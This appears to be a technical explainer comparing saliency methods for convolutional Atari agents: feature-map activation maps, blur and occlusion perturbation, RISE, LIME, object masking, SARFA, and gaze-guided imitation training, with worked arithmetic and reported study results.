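# Feature maps and input perturbation as ways to show what a convolutional agent attends to

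## How a convolutional agent sees a frame, and what a heat map of its attention claims

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment. After each action it receives a new observation and a number, the reward, and over many repetitions it adjusts itself to collect more reward. When the observations are images, the agent usually contains a convolutional neural network, which processes the image in small overlapping patches before the agent chooses an action. A convolutional agent can play an Atari game well even when its makers don't know which parts of the image its moves depend on.

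A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input, in which brightness represents how much each region matters to the network's output. Researchers adopted the method from image classification, and it is now the usual one for agents that work from images. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 90 works that explain an agent's individual choices of action, and found that most of those that do so by ranking input features use saliency maps.

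One way to make a heat map of an agent's attention is to alter the image patch by patch and measure how much the output changes. Another is to read the activations the network computes while choosing an action. These methods measure different things because of how the network is built, although their maps can look similar and people describe both as showing what the agent "attends to".

### One frame, from pixels to action

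An Atari frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the usual preparation, which converts the frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks it with the three frames before it. The stack shows which way the ball is moving, which a single frame cannot.

The best-known network for this input is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) restates its layers. The first has 32 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, 8 by 8 pixels and four frames deep, so it has 256 numbers. The network lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the products along with a constant, replaces a negative total with zero, and records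 the result. Then it shifts the filter four pixels, a distance called the stride, and repeats. The image is 84 pixels wide and high, so the filter fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions across and 20 down. Each filter therefore turns the frames into a 20 by 20 grid of numbers, called a channel. The 32 channels together are the layer's feature map.

The next layer treats this feature map as if it were an image. It has 64 filters of 4 by 4 cells with a stride of 2, which produce a 9 by 9 map. A third layer, with 64 filters of 3 by 3 cells and a stride of 1, reduces that to 7 by 7. These layers roughly preserve the layout of the screen, so a cell in the upper left of the 7 by 7 map still corresponds to the upper left of the game. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason people can extract meaning from the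 last convolutional layer. But each cell's value can change with any pixel in a patch of the input, called the cell's receptive field, and this patch widens with every layer.

After the third layer, the network puts the 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers into a single row, so they are no longer laid out as a grid. A fully connected layer of 512 units takes this row as input, and each unit has its own weight for every number. A last layer turns the 512 results into one score per action. In DQN, the score is a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and then continues with its usual behaviour. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses these layers as its Atari example.

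Other training algorithms often keep the DQN layers and change only the outputs. Every algorithm compared in *An Atari Model Zoo* uses these layers, and two of them, A2C and IMPALA, add an output that estimates the value of the current state. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its policy. The policy is the agent's rule for getting from a state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

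The best-known perturbation method for Atari agents was built on a somewhat different network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained their agents with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They gave the network one grey frame at a time, cropped to 80 by 80. The frame passes through four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of 3 by 3, a stride of 2 and a border of zeros one cell wide. Each layer halves the side of the map, from 80 to 40, 20, 10 and then 5. The final 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 numbers go into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer that replaces the four-frame stack by carrying information from one frame to the next.

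For a game with *n* actions, this network outputs one value estimate and *n* logits, which are raw scores that can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. DQN doesn't use softmax to choose an action because it compares its Q-values directly.

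| | DQN network | A3C network of Greydanus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 84 × 84, four grey frames | 80 × 80, one grey frame |
| After layer 1 | 20 × 20, 32 channels | 40 × 40, 32 channels |
| After layer 2 | 9 × 9, 64 channels | 20 × 20, 32 channels |
| After layer 3 | 7 × 7, 64 channels | 10 × 10, 32 channels |
| After layer 4 | (no fourth layer) | 5 × 5, 32 channels |
| Then | fully connected, 512 units | LSTM, 256 units |
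| Output | one Q-value per action | one logit per action, one value |

### Activity and dependence

According to Greydanus and colleagues, a saliency map for the policy should identify the key information in the current frame that the policy uses to select its action. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that people often treat such a map as the agent's "attention map". The word "attention" fits only loosely, because neither of the networks above contains an attention mechanism. Asking what a network attends to also combines two questions that can have different answers: where the network is active, and which regions its output depends on.

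Feature maps are the network's activity, so displaying that activity only requires collapsing the channels into a single grid, called an activation map, and stretching it over the frame. Liu, Zhang and Ballard (2018), in *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a toy game called Catch, in which a one-pixel ball falls down a 20 by 20 screen and the agent slides a three-pixel paddle to meet it. They dropped DQN's first layer, because the second layer normally takes a 20 by 20 input, trained the rest, and averaged the 64 channels of the last 7 by 7 map. The result was a blurry copy of the screen, with a ball in the upper corner and a paddle at the bottom.

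Then they retrained the network with the reward altered. With the discount factor (the weight on future reward) at zero, the paddle's trace became much fainter. With no reward at all, it vanished. So the activity of the last layer depends on training as well as on the pixels. This is evidence in favour of activation maps, but it comes from a few pictures of one very simple game, and it doesn't show whether the trained agent's moves depend on the cells that light up.

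A bright cell need not affect the agent's action, because the layers after the last convolutional layer determine how much each cell counts. *A Deep Multi-Level Network for Saliency Prediction* (2016), which concerns a network that predicts where people look in photographs, describes the extreme case in which the model always multiplies some cell of a feature map by zero, so that the cell has no importance whatever its activation. Suppose one cell has an activation of 9 and a weight of 0, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 6. Together they produce a score of 3. An activation map shows the first cell eighteen times as bright as the second, but erasing the first leaves the score unchanged, while erasing the second reduces it to 0.

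Most of the DQN network's parameters are in the fully connected layer that takes in the last feature map, and an activation map that averages over channels uses none of them. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) count 1,686,693 parameters in their version of the network. This layer accounts for 3,136 × 512 of them, about 1.6 million, or 95%. The convolutional filters can't make up for the omission, because each filter applies the same weights everywhere on the screen and responds to a shape in one corner as it would in another. Only the fully connected layer gives each position its own weights, 32,768 for each of the 49 cells. If the agent has learned that a ball near the paddle calls for a move and a ball near the ceiling does not, much of that knowledge may well be in this layer, where an activation map can't show it.

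(Grad-CAM, the method Luo and colleagues use, lets some of it back in. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the chosen output before adding the channels up, so that channels with little bearing on the action fade. The weight is one number per channel, however, the same for all positions.)

Perturbation directly tests whether an output depends on part of the frame. The method blurs a patch, reruns the whole network, including any fully connected or recurrent layers, and measures how far the output moves. If the output doesn't move, it did not depend on what the blur removed, no matter how active the network was there. The result holds only for that particular change and that particular output. Blurring a patch of plain black leaves it plain black, so an agent that relies on a corridor being *empty* may show no dependence on it under a blur. Greydanus and colleagues draw separate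 maps for the policy and the value, and the two often highlight different parts of the same frame.

Saran and Short (2020) encountered this distinction in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. They trained agents to imitate human players and added a penalty whenever the last convolutional layer was inactive where the human had looked. After training, the activation map showed activity in those places. They note that this shows only that the layer they had trained "behaves as expected", which seems right, since the penalty applied directly to that layer's activity. To learn whether the whole network now relied on those regions, they used the blurring method. In their Breakout example, only the network trained with gaze responded to the ball. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the gaze-trained network failed to cover both of the places the human was watching, despite the same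 penalty.

### Putting a number on how alike two maps are

Comparing activation maps with perturbation maps by eye is impractical over thousands of frames, so researchers use map-comparison scores. Guo and colleagues use the two most common.

Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two maps' cell values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the maps rise and fall together. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence first scales each map so that its cells add up to 1. For each cell, it then multiplies the reference map's value by the logarithm of that value divided by the other map's value, and adds up the results. It is zero for identical maps and rises steeply when the other map is dark where the reference is bright.

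If maps have only two cells and the reference is (0.9, 0.1), its correlation with (0.6, 0.4) is 1, because both maps have more weight on the left. The KL divergence is 0.23, because they differ in how much more. Against (0.4, 0.6), the correlation drops to −1 and the divergence rises to 0.55. Against the flat map (0.5, 0.5), correlation is undefined because a flat map has a standard deviation of zero. With two cells, correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined. KL divergence also depends on which map is the reference, so swapping the roles in the first comparison changes it from 0.23 to 0.31.

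### A map for every frame

An agent's behaviour unfolds over time, so studying it can require heat maps of many frames. This is why the speed of reading activations matters; for an occasional frame, the slower perturbation method would be enough. Greydanus and colleagues worked from saliency videos, with three episodes of 2,000 frames each for the strong agents they studied first. They found that a Breakout agent switches into digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks within a single frame, a change that a sparse sample of stills could easily miss. Luo and colleagues, who work with a simulated drone, would like maps in real time. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second.

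Training is even more demanding, because the gaze penalty of Saran and Short needs a map for every image in every batch, at every training step, and one of their set-ups uses batches of 50 images. Perturbation takes hundreds of passes through the network for each image. Nikulin and colleagues find its pictures clearer than plain gradient maps but say it takes a lot of computation. The activation map comes from the single pass that training makes anyway, so Saran and Short used it in their penalty and kept the blur for a check at the end. But in the DQN-sized network, the activation map has only 49 cells to cover 7,056 pixels.

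## The case for perturbing the input

A researcher who alters the input can choose where to make each change and how closely to space the changes, so the detail of the map doesn't depend on the 7 by 7 grid at the end of the network. The idea came from image classification, where Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they covered different parts of the photograph with a grey square and monitored the output. Greydanus and colleagues applied the idea to Atari agents in 2018, using a blur instead of a square. The main studies of agents that build on it date from 2018 to 2020 and cover small networks that play Atari games and programs that play chess and Go.

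### From one blur to a map

The method first makes a blurred copy of the whole current frame, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. It then mixes this copy into the original around one chosen point. A mask *M* sets the proportions. It holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, in the shape of a two-dimensional Gaussian with its peak at the chosen point and a variance of 25, which means a standard deviation of 5 pixels. For every pixel,

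perturbed = original × (1 − *M*) + blurred × *M*

At the chosen point, the result comes almost entirely from the blurred copy, while far away the frame is unchanged. If the mask peaks at 1, its value is about 0.61 five pixels from the centre and 0.14 at ten. Suppose the frame has a single white pixel, with value 1, on a black background. The blur spreads the pixel's brightness over its neighbourhood and leaves only about 0.02 in place. The pixel's value therefore falls to about 0.02 when the mask is centred on it, and to about 0.40 when the mask is centred five pixels away. Greydanus and colleagues think of this as adding spatial uncertainty. For example, blurring the ball in Pong gives the policy less information about where the ball is.

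The perturbed frame then goes through the network. Only the current frame changes, so the LSTM keeps the memory it built up from the true earlier frames. The score for the chosen point is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits:

*S* = ½ Σ (logit before − logit after)²

A second map uses the value estimate *V* in the same way, with *S* = ½ (*V* before − *V* after)². One network produces both outputs, so a single pass is enough for both maps. Greydanus and colleagues draw the policy's map in blue and the value's in red. They also tried softmax probabilities instead of logits, and found that logits gave sharper maps.

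The method repeats this at every fifth pixel across and down, then stretches the resulting small grid of scores to the size of the frame.

Most earlier work on agents had used the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which takes less computation because one backward pass through the network gives a value for every pixel. Greydanus and colleagues found these gradient maps hard to read. They suggest that a gradient picks out whichever tiny change of pixels would move the output most, and that such a change seldom resembles anything that could happen in the game. The blur score also approximates a squared rate of change, but along a direction with a physical meaning, which is having less information about one place. Greydanus and colleagues offer this difference as a hypothesis about why their maps are clearer, and support it with side-by-side pictures.

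### The number of passes

Sampling an 80 by 80 frame at every fifth pixel gives 16 points along each side, so one map takes 16 × 16 = 256 perturbed passes, plus one pass for the original frame. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 perturbed passes. For the videos that Greydanus and colleagues studied, even the coarser spacing takes about 1.5 million passes per game. Producing live maps for an agent that makes 15 decisions a second would take 3,840 perturbed passes a second.

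The passes don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run many at once, and on good hardware the wait is shorter than the number of passes suggests. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) timed the blur method on DQN agents with 84 by 84 frames. Each map took 22.8 seconds with a blur at every pixel, 5.8 seconds at every second pixel and 2.6 seconds at every third. At that rate, a blur at every fifth pixel would take about one second.

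The network accounts for only part of that time. In tests by Huber and colleagues, another method with the same spacing took 23.7 seconds with blurred circles and 12.1 seconds with plain black ones. Making the blurs therefore seems to take about as long as running the agent on them, so a faster blur would help nearly as much as a faster network.

### What the blurs showed in Pong, Breakout and other games

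The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. The maps showed that while the ball approached, the policy's logits responded to blurs on the agent's own paddle and to almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the agent hit the shot, they responded to blurs on the ball. Before seeing the maps, Greydanus and colleagues had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They conclude instead that it exploits a deterministic game, in which the ball and the opponent always move in the same way, to carry out a precise series of moves without watching closely. In their view, it has overfitted to this one opponent.

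The map supports a narrower claim than that. Blurring the ball *in the current frame* barely moves the logits. But the LSTM has received the ball in every earlier frame and can carry its position and speed forward, so an agent that tracks the ball carefully might produce the same map. To separate the two explanations, one would have to change the opponent's behaviour or the ball's path and see whether the agent still wins. (Atrey, Clary and Jensen question this kind of step from map to explanation in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019).)

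Greydanus and colleagues examined the memory itself by shrinking the LSTM's stored values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits the idea that the agent relies on remembered frames when the ball matters most. They call this preliminary because the policy may be sensitive to *any* disturbance at that moment.

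In Breakout, the value map gave the clearest picture of the tunnelling strategy. The map was fairly inactive before the tunnel began, although one might expect good places for a tunnel to matter to the agent from early in the game. Twenty frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, the maps suggest that the agent aimed its shots. The policy map marked one particular alien, the agent fired at it, and the value map then marked the same alien shortly before the reward arrived.

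The method may have been most useful on agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors they had cleared of dots, apparently as a proxy for their own position, but not to the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the reward, and they found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost. That finding holds whether or not the maps were accurate.

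### Agents with a known answer

It is hard to check a map of what an ordinary Atari agent attends to, because nobody knows in advance what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues therefore trained agents to predict a strong expert agent's policy from frames with "hint pixels" added at the top. The brightness of these pixels encoded the expert's most probable action, so the researchers knew what the agents would rely on. A control group was trained the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself.

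The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames. By then every agent scored at or above human level on average, and the researchers couldn't tell the overfitted agents from the others by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished the two kinds in all three games and showed the overfitted agents responding to the hint pixels.

This is better evidence than the Pong story because we can compare the result with a right answer. But it is an easy case, since the hints are tiny, the blur almost erases them, and the training strongly encouraged the agent to depend on them. A method could pass this test and still miss dependences that are weaker or spread over a large area.

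Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to judge two Breakout agents, one overfitted and one control. The students answered questions after watching plain videos of the agents, and again after watching the same videos with saliency maps added. After the plain videos, 48.4% said the overfitted agent had the more robust strategy and 35.5% chose the control. After seeing the maps, 25.8% chose the overfitted agent and 58.1% the control. The share who couldn't tell was 16.1% both times. When asked what the overfitted agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% named the ball after the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

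That is a sizeable change, but the study had no group that watched the plain videos twice. The task also suits the maps unusually well, because the flaw is a few dots, which the map highlights.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study at the same university, with less encouraging results. In it, 124 participants without a background in AI followed an agent through a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the agent's predictions for each type of reward, or both. These maps also came from perturbations, but the perturbations changed an object's properties instead of patches. For example, they turned a friend into an enemy or changed an object's health by 30%.

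Afterwards the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen maps scored somewhat better than those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The reward bars had a clearer effect (p = 0.012), and people who saw both did significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). So a map can help people spot a flaw planted in one place, but the evidence that it helps them understand an agent in general is weaker.

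### Other ways to remove part of an image

Blurring is one way to remove information from an image. Other methods differ in what they remove at each step and in how they turn the results into a map.

**Occlusion** covers part of the input with a patch, originally a grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and recording the change in output at each position as the value there. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a 29 by 29 patch and a step of 3 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 passes. Huber and colleagues also tried a black patch on Atari frames. Most of the games have a dark background, so a black patch nearly deletes whatever it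 covers.

**RISE** (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of the image at once. It makes a mask by drawing a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens some regions. It repeats this with many masks and records the output each time. If we ignore the smoothing, a pixel's value is the average output over the masks that kept that pixel (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020).

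Suppose an image is divided into a left and a right half, and the output is 0.9 with both halves visible, 0.8 with the left alone, 0.1 with the right alone and 0 with neither. Each half's score is the average output when that half is visible, so the left scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the right scores (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The right half contributes little, but its score is raised by the case where the left is visible too. Only the differences between regions are meaningful in such a map, and making them reliable takes many masks. Huber and colleagues tried between 500 and 3,000 masks per frame, and with 3,000 a map took about five seconds.

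**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), first divides the image into irregular regions of similar pixels, called superpixels. It greys out random sets of them and records the output for each set. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels were visible, giving more weight to samples close to the original image. Each superpixel's coefficient becomes its value on the map. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with the default of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. The linear model uses only the regions, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains, so a ball in the same superpixel as part of the background gets the same score as that background.

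**Object masking** removes one whole object at a time. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of an object, such as a ghost, across the screen to find where it matches. They then paint over the object with the background colour and subtract the new Q-value of the chosen action from the old one. A positive score means that the object raised the agent's expected reward, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

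The stated requirement is 2*k* passes for *k* objects, but *k* + 1 would be enough because the original frame needs only one pass. Ten objects would then take 11 passes, compared with 257 for the blur grid. However, someone has to supply a template for every kind of object, and the map can't show anything that has no template.

Iyer and colleagues also tested their maps on people. Forty participants watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and predicted its next move, half of them with object maps and half with ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference. Results varied widely between some scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the dots. The map seems to have helped there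 because the agent didn't make the move a human player would.

### Which change in the output should count

The output-change score combines a blur's effects on all the outputs into one number, half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an agent has three actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, so it prefers the first. A blur that lowers the first logit to 1 and leaves the others unchanged scores ½ (1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5. A blur that raises all three logits by 1 scores ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5.

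But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the second blur leaves every probability unchanged. The first blur lowers the probability of the preferred action from 0.63 to 0.38. Greydanus and colleagues' score therefore gives three times as much weight to the region that has no effect on the policy.

The problem is harder to avoid with Q-values, because they measure how good the situation is as well as how good each action is. Anything that makes the situation look better raises every Q-value.

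Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, start from a chess position with the same difficulty. The chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, which traps the black rook and queen. The white queen has no part in this, but removing it makes every white move much worse, so both the squared-change score and the object-masking score mark it as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, so the squared-change score also marks the pawn as important, though it has nothing to do with the move Stockfish chose.

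Their score, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a term for each of these. The first is *specificity*. It applies softmax to the Q-values and takes the fall in the probability of the chosen action, Δ*p*. A change that affects all the actions equally gives Δ*p* = 0. The second is *relevance*. It leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the others before and after the perturbation, and takes the KL divergence *D* between the two results. The more the other actions shift relative to one another, the lower the relevance:

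*K* = 1 / (1 + *D*)

SARFA is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low whenever either of them is low:

*S* = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

The same formulas apply to the logits in the example. For the first blur, Δ*p* is 0.63 − 0.38, or 0.245 before rounding. The other two logits haven't changed, so *D* is 0 and *K* is 1, and the score is 0.49/1.245, about 0.39. For the second blur, Δ*p* is 0 and so is the score. A third blur, which leaves the preferred action's logit unchanged but raises the last logit from 0.5 to 1.5, tests the relevance term.

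| Logits after the blur | Half the squared change (Greydanus and colleagues) | Change in the chosen action (Iyer and colleagues) | SARFA (Puri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |

SARFA orders these cases sensibly, but the relevance term *K* has almost no effect on the result. In the third case *D* is 0.12 and *K* is 0.89, which gives a score of 0.215, compared with 0.218 if *K* were 1. The harmonic mean stays close to twice the smaller number when the other is much larger, so *K* hardly matters as long as Δ*p* is small. *K* matters more when a perturbation drastically reshuffles the probabilities of the other actions, but even then *D* has to reach 1 before *K* falls to a half. Nearly all of the improvement in this example comes from using a probability instead of raw logits.

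Puri and colleagues tested the score on 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and their majority vote decided the final list. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen piece from the experts' list scores higher than a randomly chosen piece outside it 92% of the time. The figure stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed an irrelevant piece from each position. Both rival scores did worse, as did each of SARFA's terms alone, which suggests that relevance matters more in real positions than in the small example above.

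They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with either of the other two kinds. Puri and colleagues write that the object-masking maps were marginally better than no map, but according to their figures, the players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with those maps as with none.

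It's unclear how much this tells us about the program, though. A map of Stockfish's choice works as a hint in a puzzle where Stockfish finds the right move, and the best hint marks the pieces a strong human would look at. Huber and colleagues point out that agreement with the experts' list shows that a map matches human reasoning, which may not be the agent's. They later found some computational support for the criticism that Greydanus and colleagues' score takes in every action. The arithmetic is a stronger argument for SARFA's specificity term, because a score that rises when the policy stays the same can't be a good measure of what the policy depends on.

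### Frames the agent has never seen

A more general objection applies to every method that alters the input. The perturbed image may be unlike anything in the network's training, so the output may change because the image is strange and not because it lacks some piece of information. Agarwal and Nguyen give the example of a photograph of a freight car, for which the classifier's probability of "freight car" was 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out pieces of the background and left the car in view. If these results were taken at face value, the background would matter far more than the car.

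A plain fill can also introduce evidence that wasn't in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas as a balloon. Greydanus and colleagues similarly argue that grey squares add a new colour and sharp edges, and might even make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant.

They respond by using a blur. It uses only the brightness already in the frame, and the mask fades out gradually, so it adds no edges and little other new information. This argument seems right within its limits, and it is a good reason to prefer a blur to a grey square.

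However, a blur that adds little to an image may also leave much of its information in place. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, cut out the bird in each and filled the gap in several ways. A classifier that was right on 92.3% of the originals was still right on 26.4% when the bird was only blurred. It was right on 13.3% with a grey fill and 8.9% with a background painted in by a generative model (a network that produces plausible image content). Random noise gave the lowest figure, 4.4%, but noise is also the least natural fill, so it is unclear whether the classifier failed because the bird was missing or because the noise confused it. Even blurring the entire photograph left an average confidence of 0.32, where a random guess would give 0.001. Petsiuk and colleagues also observed that a good classifier can fill in the detail removed by a small blur from what remains.

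A crude fill tends to make unimportant regions look important, while a gentle blur tends to miss regions that matter. The bird figures don't carry over directly to Atari, where a ball is only a few pixels wide and a blur nearly erases it. But a classifier's training data probably included some out-of-focus photographs, while an Atari agent has been trained only on sharp sprites, so a blurred ball may be less like what the agent was trained on than a blurred bird is for the classifier.

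Removing whole objects avoids this in some games. A Ms. Pac-Man screen with one ghost fewer is possible, and a chess position usually remains legal without one of its pawns. But Puri and colleagues point out that the same approach would remove the paddle from Pong, which never happens in the game, and that they had to forbid removing kings in chess. They also note that removing pieces, like blurring an empty corridor, can't show that an empty space mattered, and that testing one feature at a time misses features that matter only in combination.

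Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy is to fill every gap with the generative model. Their model takes 0.2 seconds per image, so filling the 256 points of the Atari grid one by one would add about 51 seconds to each frame. The fill also has to look realistic to people and preserve the details the agent uses. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a generative model on Atari frames for another purpose, and checked it by letting agents play from its reconstructions instead of the real screen. With a standard model, a Pong agent's average score dropped from 14 to −8 because the reconstructions tended to omit the ball. Weighting the training towards regions with large gradients in the agent raised the score to 4. It returned to 14 only when they also trained the model to produce frames that lead to the same agent output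 as the originals. In Q\*bert, the agent scored only 31 with both changes, compared with 64 on the real screen.

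## The case for reading the feature maps

The network has to compute its feature maps to choose an action, so reading them takes no extra passes. But there is too much to look at. DQN's last feature map holds 64 numbers in each of its 49 cells, for every frame. Adding up the channels is the simplest way to reduce them to a picture. Grad-CAM uses one backward pass to weight each channel by its effect on the chosen action. Researchers can also work out what single channels respond to, then switch them off and see whether the agent plays differently.

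### Collapsing the channels into one grid

An activation map shows one number per cell, so the channels' values at each cell have to be combined. The usual choice is to take their mean. Another is the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A third is a 1 × 1 filter, which takes a weighted sum of the channels, with the same weights at every cell. The mean is a 1 × 1 filter with equal weights.

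These choices can rank the same cells differently. Suppose three channels have the values 3, 0 and 0 at one cell and 1, 1 and 1 at another. Both cells have a mean of 1, but their norms are 3 and about 1.7, because the norm gives more weight to a strong response in a single channel. A 1 × 1 filter with weights of 0, 1 and 1 gives 0 and 2, so the second cell is brighter.

Saran, Zhang, Short and Niekum, who use human gaze to guide imitation agents, collapse the channels into one map with a 1 × 1 filter. They say their method adds no learnable parameters, which suggests that the filter's weights are fixed. They make the best case for such a crude map because they use it to train agents, not only to inspect them.

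### Training an agent through its activation map

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of someone else playing. Saran and colleagues used Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of four people playing Atari games while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players had time to look at everything that mattered before each move. A separate network learned from these recordings to predict a gaze map for any frame. The agents trained on its predictions and don't need gaze data when they play.

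Training compares two grids for each frame. One is the gaze map *g*, scaled so that its cells add up to 1. The other is the activation map of the last convolutional layer, which a softmax turns into shares *f* that also add up to 1. The gaze loss is the KL divergence between them, with the gaze map as the reference:

gaze loss = Σ *g* × log(*g* / *f*)

The agent minimises a weighted sum of two losses, (1 − α) × imitation loss + α × gaze loss. The imitation loss measures how badly the agent reproduces the recorded play, and α sets the weight of the gaze loss.

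Suppose a frame has four cells, and the human looks equally at the ball in the first and the paddle in the second, so that *g* is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If the layer is equally active everywhere, *f* is 0.25 in each cell and the loss is 0.69. If the layer is barely active at the ball, and *f* is (0.01, 0.49, 0.25, 0.25), the loss is 1.97. The loss penalizes missing something the human looked at much more than being active in too many places.

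Saran and colleagues want it this way because people may rely on things they remember or see without looking straight at them. But they overstate this when they say that activity outside the human's gaze carries no penalty. The shares add up to 1, so activity in the third cell takes share away from the first two, and the loss reaches zero only when the two maps are identical. The penalty also shows in the derivative of the loss with respect to a cell's activation before the softmax, which is *f* − *g*. In the example with the missed ball, the derivative is −0.49 at the ball, so training raises the activation there, and 0.25 in the third cell, so training lowers it.

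A loss like this requires a differentiable map, because the training algorithm adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would change the loss. An activation map is differentiable.

A perturbation map would also meet this requirement, because the blur score is computed from the network's outputs. But the blur grid takes 257 forward passes per frame, so a batch of 50 frames would need 12,850 forward passes per training step instead of 50, plus a backward pass through each.

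The computation that perturbation requires is a good reason to use activation maps here, but that argument is an inference from the arithmetic, and Saran and colleagues don't make it. They chose the last convolutional layer because, in image classifiers, it offers the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. When they call their method efficient, they mean that it adds no parameters and learns from few demonstrations.

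### How much the gaze loss helped

Saran and colleagues added the gaze loss to three imitation methods and tested each on 20 Atari games.

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as classification, with a frame as the input and the human's action as the correct label. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) works without a record of the human's actions. The agent first plays by itself to learn which action leads from one frame to the next, uses this to guess what the human did, and then applies BC to the guessed actions. T-REX starts with recordings ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to predict rewards whose total is higher for better recordings, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent on those rewards.

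Saran and colleagues highlight average gains of 95%, 343% and 390% over the same methods without gaze. For each method, they quote the larger gain from the amounts of demonstration data tested, so the three averages come from different amounts of data. Their game-by-game scores also show that one game accounts for much of each average.

| | BC | BCO | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 15 minutes | 300 minutes | 30 minutes |
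| Games with a higher score | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average gain | 95% | 343% | 390% |
| Median gain | 47% | 11% | 71% |
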